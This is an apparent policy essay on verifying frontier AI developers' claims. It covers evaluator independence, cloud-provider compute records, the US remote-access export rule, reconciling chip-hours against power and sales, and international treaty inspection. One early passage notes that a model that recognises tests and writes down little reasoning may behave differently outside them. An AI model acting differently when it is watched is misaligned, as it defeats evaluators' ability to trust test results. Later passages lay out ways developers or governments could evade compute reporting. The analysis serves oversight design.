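The bill would fill a gap in existing law, under which a state official who doubted a company's test results would have few ways to repeat the test. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the state.

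### What evaluators could still miss

Evaluators can test only the models they know about. A company could train another model with a contractor, or let its staff use a new version for weeks before telling evaluators about it. Evaluators also look only for abilities that someone has thought of, and a model may gain new ones after testing, when users connect it to better tools. If a model recognises tests and writes down little of its reasoning, even complete access to its files may not reveal what it would do outside tests.

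Evaluators may also have reasons not to test thoroughly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers, so an evaluator could follow all the rules while negotiating a job with the company under review. The rules also can't address evaluators' fear that a company won't invite them back after a critical report.

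Few people have the skills to evaluate models, and they move between employers. *Trust but Verify* was co-written by someone who now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. Barring developers from hiring evaluators for a year or two would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, though it might also discourage good people from becoming evaluators. If a state chose the evaluators and paid them from a fee on developers, evaluators would not have to fear that a company would stop inviting them back.

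Tests run by the developer and tests run by embedded evaluators differ mainly in the first column of the table below.

| Quantity | Independent record | Few reporters | Common unit | Hard to hide or move | Hard to do without | Link to purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Weak: each developer uses its own code | Strong: a few developers | Weak: text and tokens differ | Weak: cheap to make it look worse | Weak: reinforcement learning can replace it | Fair: misses later training |
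| Capability tests by the developer | Weak for internal models, fair for public ones | Strong | Fair: scores depend on effort and tools | Fair: a low score costs sales, but only for public models | Strong: the ability is what makes the model dangerous | Strong for abilities that someone tests |
| Capability tests by embedded evaluators | Fair: depends on access and on who appoints them | Strong | Fair: evaluators can use the same tools everywhere | Fair: undeclared models, and models that recognise tests | Strong | Strong for abilities that someone tests |

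The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan's post mentions outside checks but OpenAI's essays on pacing do not. Until evaluators have real access, the limits under discussion would depend on each company's measurements of itself, and a company near the limit would have billions of dollars at stake in the result.

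## Outside reporters and cross-checks

Employees report their wages accurately because their employers send the tax office the same figures. A regulator could trust an AI developer's figures more if someone outside the company kept a matching record. Every anchor has at least one outsider who keeps such a record, but each sees only part of what a regulator needs to know.

| Anchor | Outsiders with a record | What the record leaves out |
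|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers, factories and memory makers | Owners after the first sale |
| Training compute | Cloud providers, if the developer rents its chips | What the chips computed |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Power generated on site |
| Model weights | Hosts, if secure hardware reports the file's hash | Copies on other machines |
| Revenue | Financial auditors, banks, marketplaces and business customers | Free and internal use |
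| Capability | Public testers, and embedded evaluators where a company admits them | Models the company doesn't disclose |

Cloud providers are the nearest counterpart to employers. They count chip-hours (one chip used for one hour) to bill their customers, so they would keep these records even without a safety law.

### What a cloud provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud providers protect the models on their machines, keep records, check customers' claims, and refuse service to customers who break the rules. They used interviews and published privacy policies to work out what providers already record and how easily a customer could falsify it.

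| Record | Does the provider keep it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, location | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and network traffic across a cluster | Yes | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
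| The customer's code and data | No | Providers can't normally look |

An employer knows who a worker is and how much it paid them. A provider knows how much computing it sold, but a customer can mislead it about who is buying, and the provider can't see what the chips are doing.

The amount still gives an upper bound on the customer's training compute. But a developer could rent 5,000 H100s from each of four providers for 90 days and stay below California's threshold at each one, while the combined total could reach 1.6 × 10^26 operations. When a worker has several jobs, tax offices add up the employers' reports, and an AI regulator would have to do the same with the providers' reports. Bank customers use a similar trick, called structuring, when they split a large payment into several small ones to avoid an automatic report.

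Providers could also try to identify training runs from their technical records. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy on a collection of more than 3,000 jobs, but they doubt that the classifiers would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had run most such test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even 95 per cent accuracy may be too low. If a provider ran 2,000 large jobs and ten were undeclared training runs, a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate would flag about 100 legitimate jobs along with nine or ten of the undeclared runs.

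A provider could do something similar to withholding by refusing to start a very large job until the customer proved that it had notified the government. This would prevent a violation, whereas a report would only reveal it afterwards.

### Checking who the customer is

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model, as banks do when someone opens an account. President Biden's executive order that year adopted part of the idea, calling for providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024, but the order is no longer in force.

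Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers above a frontier threshold. Few customers rent on that scale, so providers could investigate each one. Providers could use the banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. A simple check of names and addresses would catch only careless customers, because a shell company can have a real address and a real bank account.

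Export controls brought back identity checks. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the conditions the US government set in January for selling certain chips to China. The Chinese importer must vet its customers, and the American exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely.

### The American rule on remote access

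Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 Commerce Department opinion that export controls didn't cover selling computing over a network. The department reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, narrowed that gap from 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

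Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, which would take about 15 months to reach 10^25 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation.

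The duty continues after the sale. A data centre that bought chips to serve European carmakers needs a licence if it later rents more than the limit to a Chinese developer. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". For a business that depends on buying new chips every year, those restrictions could be a far heavier penalty than a fine.

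The rule makes data centres responsible for knowing who ultimately owns their customers. It adds up the computing power at linked sites, but a customer could apparently stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. Training one model across ten sites would be slow, but the customer could still run finished models there.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. To apply the exemption, a data centre must know what its customer is computing, which is what providers know least about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the system behind Instagram's feed is a large transformer, the same type of network that language models use. A provider that saw only chip-hours would struggle to tell a recommender system from a language model.

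The rule doesn't help much with domestic safety laws, because it concerns who gets computing power and covers American developers only as exporters. But it shows that a government can make data centres check their customers, and a safety law could impose the same duty for a different purpose.

### Renters and owners

Some AI developers are their own cloud provider, whereas an employee and an employer are separate parties. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which Epoch calls tentative.

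| Developer | Computing used, in H100-equivalents | Rented or owned | Main outside records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented | Cloud providers, including Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Mostly rented | Cloud providers, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Google DeepMind | Probably less than half of the 4 to 5 million that Google owns | Owned by Google | Chip factories, utilities |
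| Meta's frontier lab | Part of the 2.3 million that Meta owns | Mostly owned | Chipmakers, utilities; cloud providers for the rented part |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly owned | Chipmakers, utilities |

Epoch AI estimates that the labs at Google and Meta together use roughly 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips, or about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Outside providers therefore supply a little under half of the computing that the five developers use. By comparison, third parties in Denmark report 95 per cent of income to the tax authority.

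Google is the most difficult case. It designs its own AI chips, owns data centres, rents computing to other companies and trains its own models. Heim and colleagues would apply a computing provider's duties to such companies too, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by calling its computing use internal. This would at least standardise the records, but Google would still be reporting on itself. An authority could compare Google's figures with those of the factories that make its chips and the utilities that supply its electricity.

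Rental arrangements can also change quickly. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI is now an outside reporter on Anthropic, which is both its competitor and a customer it wouldn't want to lose.

Providers also invest in the developers they serve, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. Suppose a provider owned a tenth of a developer worth $500 billion. If an honest report led to a delay that cut the developer's value by 2 per cent, the provider would lose $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

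A provider's conflict of interest matters less when it reports chip-hours than when it judges how a customer used them. The provider and the customer both record the same bill, so a false total would have to fool both companies' accountants. But the accounts would look the same whether the chips were training a model or answering questions. A regulator should therefore ask providers for hours, chip types and cluster sizes, and judge for itself what the customer was doing.

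Developers that own their chips still have customers, who could act as outside checkers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of frontier models, with penalties for companies that buy access to an unregistered one. The penalties would give buyers a reason to check that a model is registered. Employers similarly face penalties already if they fail to check that a new worker may legally work. The government could also halt sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. But a model that a developer uses only internally has no outside buyers to check its registration.

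### Reconciling one developer's records

These records are most useful together. Suppose a developer declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, and an authority wants to account for everything the site did over 90 days.

1. The chip register gives the maximum. Over 2,160 hours, 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours.
2. The utility's meter reads 21.6 gigawatt-hours. At a round one kilowatt per H100, this is also 21.6 million chip-hours, so the chips were running almost all the time.
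3. At 35 per cent utilisation, those chip-hours amount to about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.
4. The declared run explains 10^25 of that, or 7.9 million chip-hours. Something else must explain the other 1.7 × 10^25, or 13.7 million chip-hours.

The developer says the remaining time went to serving customers, and its bills show that it sold 40 trillion tokens. The authority runs the same model on an H100 and finds the chip produces 3 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the sales would have taken 13.3 million chip-hours, which leaves only 0.4 million unexplained.

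The match is less reassuring than it looks, because each step depends on an uncertain figure.

| Assumption | Plausible range | What it does to the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt per H100 | 0.7 for the chip alone to 1.7 for the whole site | The meter could mean 12.7 to 30.9 million chip-hours, though the chip count caps it at 21.6 million |
| 35% utilisation in training | 25% to 50% | The declared run took 5.6 to 11.1 million chip-hours |
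| 3 million tokens per chip-hour | 1.5 to 6 million | Sales took 6.7 to 26.7 million chip-hours |
| 16-bit numbers | 8-bit or 16-bit | 8-bit training would roughly halve the time for the declared run |

If the model could really produce 6 million tokens an hour, the sales would account for only 6.7 million chip-hours. The other 7 million would be enough for a secret run of almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as large as the declared one. A developer could create this gap by giving the authority slow software for its speed test.

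*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that chip utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, and that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent. A cautious authority would assume 50 per cent, so that a cheating developer that used its chips efficiently couldn't hide spare chip time. But an honest developer that managed only 35 per cent would then appear to be hiding 2.4 million chip-hours. Inspectors could help inefficient developers reach the assumed level, possibly with compensation.

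Suppose the developer secretly trained a second 10^25 model. It would need to invent customers for 7.9 million chip-hours, or about 24 trillion tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, the fake sales would total about $119 million. The developer would have to forge invoices and bank payments, mislead its financial auditors and perhaps pay tax on the income it reported.

A developer could much more easily claim that free users or its own staff had used the tokens, because neither leaves a payment record. An authority should therefore concentrate on unbilled use, asking for logs and rerunning a sample of the answers. It could also look for the regular power pattern of training and, if the developer rented its chips, ask the provider for network records. To hide the run, the developer would have to falsify or disguise all of this evidence and keep the engineers who worked on the run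 quiet.

Reconciliation works best for small developers, because the same percentage error hides far more computing at a large developer. At OpenAI's size, accounts that balanced to within 5 per cent over 90 days could still hide two training runs of 10^26 operations each.

### Three tasks for an international agreement

Reconciliation covers only sites the authority knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that the authority must control any group of chips large enough to break an agreement. They divide the work into three tasks, each with a rough counterpart in taxation.

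- Keep new chips inside the system. Inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, as customs officers follow cargo. If this fails, governments can stop the few factories that make the chips.
- Find chips that are already hidden. This is like looking for businesses that never registered for tax.
- Watch the chips inside the system. This is like auditing businesses that did register. If other checks fail, inspectors can cut the power to a site.

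If the first task succeeds, owners of secret sites can't add to their stock, so inspectors would need to find only the hidden chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

The search for hidden sites is still the task most likely to fail, because as dangerous models need fewer chips, the sites can be smaller and look like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that they focused mostly on watching known chips. The proposals set outright bans at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site would need about 370,000 H100s to reach the highest threshold in 90 days, but only about 370 to reach the lowest.

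*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely separate sources of evidence about activity involving thousands of chips over several months. The chips' own security features would record what they ran, outside devices would capture the data that passes between chips, and sensors would measure things like power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

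Extra layers of verification help if they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers independently had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 94 per cent of the time. But the same spy or bribed official might defeat several layers at once, which would lower that figure.

The layers of checks also need to cover every way of cheating. Suppose inspectors caught 95 per cent of false declarations and 90 per cent of undeclared work at known sites, but only 30 per cent of hidden sites. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site, so its chance of getting caught would be 30 per cent however good the other checks were.

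### When a government helps its developers cheat

A domestic tax office can demand records from a bank and prosecute an employer that files false reports, but treaty inspectors have only the access that the host country allows. If that country's government wants to hide a training run, it can order the cloud provider, the utility and the chip factory to give matching false figures, so comparing their reports would reveal no discrepancies.

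A government can also silence employees who might expose the fraud. It can make talking a crime, put informers among the staff and choose only loyal people for the project. It may control the phones and computers that a whistleblower would use.

Inspectors need records that the host government doesn't control. When Chinese importers understated what they brought in, Hong Kong's separate figures revealed it. For AI, the equivalents are foreign chipmakers' sales records, satellite images, intelligence, and sensors that the inspectors install themselves. Foreign sales records would cover very little in a country that made its own chips.

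Nuclear inspection is a partial model for verifying AI development. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's declarations are correct and complete, and other governments may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Inspectors of AI development would also need to protect company secrets. They could read sensor logs on site while the owner watched, instead of sending the logs abroad.

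Inspectors would also have to work out whom to blame. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring providers and governments to report violations on their own machines or territory. A provider that quickly reported a customer's secret run would help clear itself, while one that said nothing would look complicit. This suspicion would be unfair to a provider that the customer had fooled, so the law would need to define how carefully providers must check.

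Much of the evidence would be ambiguous. Inspectors could start by asking for an explanation, then investigate one site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, and finally insist that the country turn off some of its chips during the inquiry. Turning off 100,000 H100s for two weeks would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour. A country that expected to pay this for a false alarm would resist giving inspectors the power to demand a shutdown.

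Punishing a country that cheats is even harder. A tax evader who is caught pays money to the treasury, and the tax system carries on. The members of a treaty could impose sanctions or stop selling chips to the country, but their most obvious response would be to resume their own banned training. That threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out would increase the danger the treaty was meant to reduce. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss how members would respond to a violation or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

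### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, who could expose different violations. Engineers know which models they trained, data centre staff know which clusters were busy, and suppliers know where they delivered equipment. An inspector could show employees the part of the company's declaration that concerns their work and ask whether it is true.

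Employees also need a safe way to answer. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer the employer or the government has compromised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the company regularly send its relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could identify the person who talked. Inspectors would have to check that the company hadn't left out the people who knew most.

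Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips help collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. The same formula would offer too little under SB 53, because 30 per cent of the $1 million maximum fine is $300,000, and an engineer at a leading AI company may have shares worth many times that. A legislature could raise the fines or pay fixed rewards, but it should pay only for claims that inspectors confirm, since large rewards would also attract false claims.

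A provider that could lose its supply of chips for misreporting would have a strong reason to report honestly, while one facing a small fine might side with its customer. A legislature could also protect providers that report suspicions in good faith from lawsuits by their customers.

### What remains untested

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on published research and 18 expert interviews rather than a trial of the six layers. It concludes that governments could eventually become confident in such a system, but that a cheat could probably get around the chip features and outside devices until engineers solve several problems. Many of the devices don't exist yet. The three layers that rely on people are ready sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

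The American remote-access rule is too new to have any compliance figures. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the 12 million limit or how it adds up linked sites.

Domestic reconciliation would be the easiest check to try. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a state could ask each company and its providers separately for their chip-hours over the same 90 days and compare the totals. The difference would give regulators their first measured error rate for an AI anchor. They could then check how much of its own chip use each developer can account for with bills and logs. Google has no independent provider to supply a figure for the same comparison.
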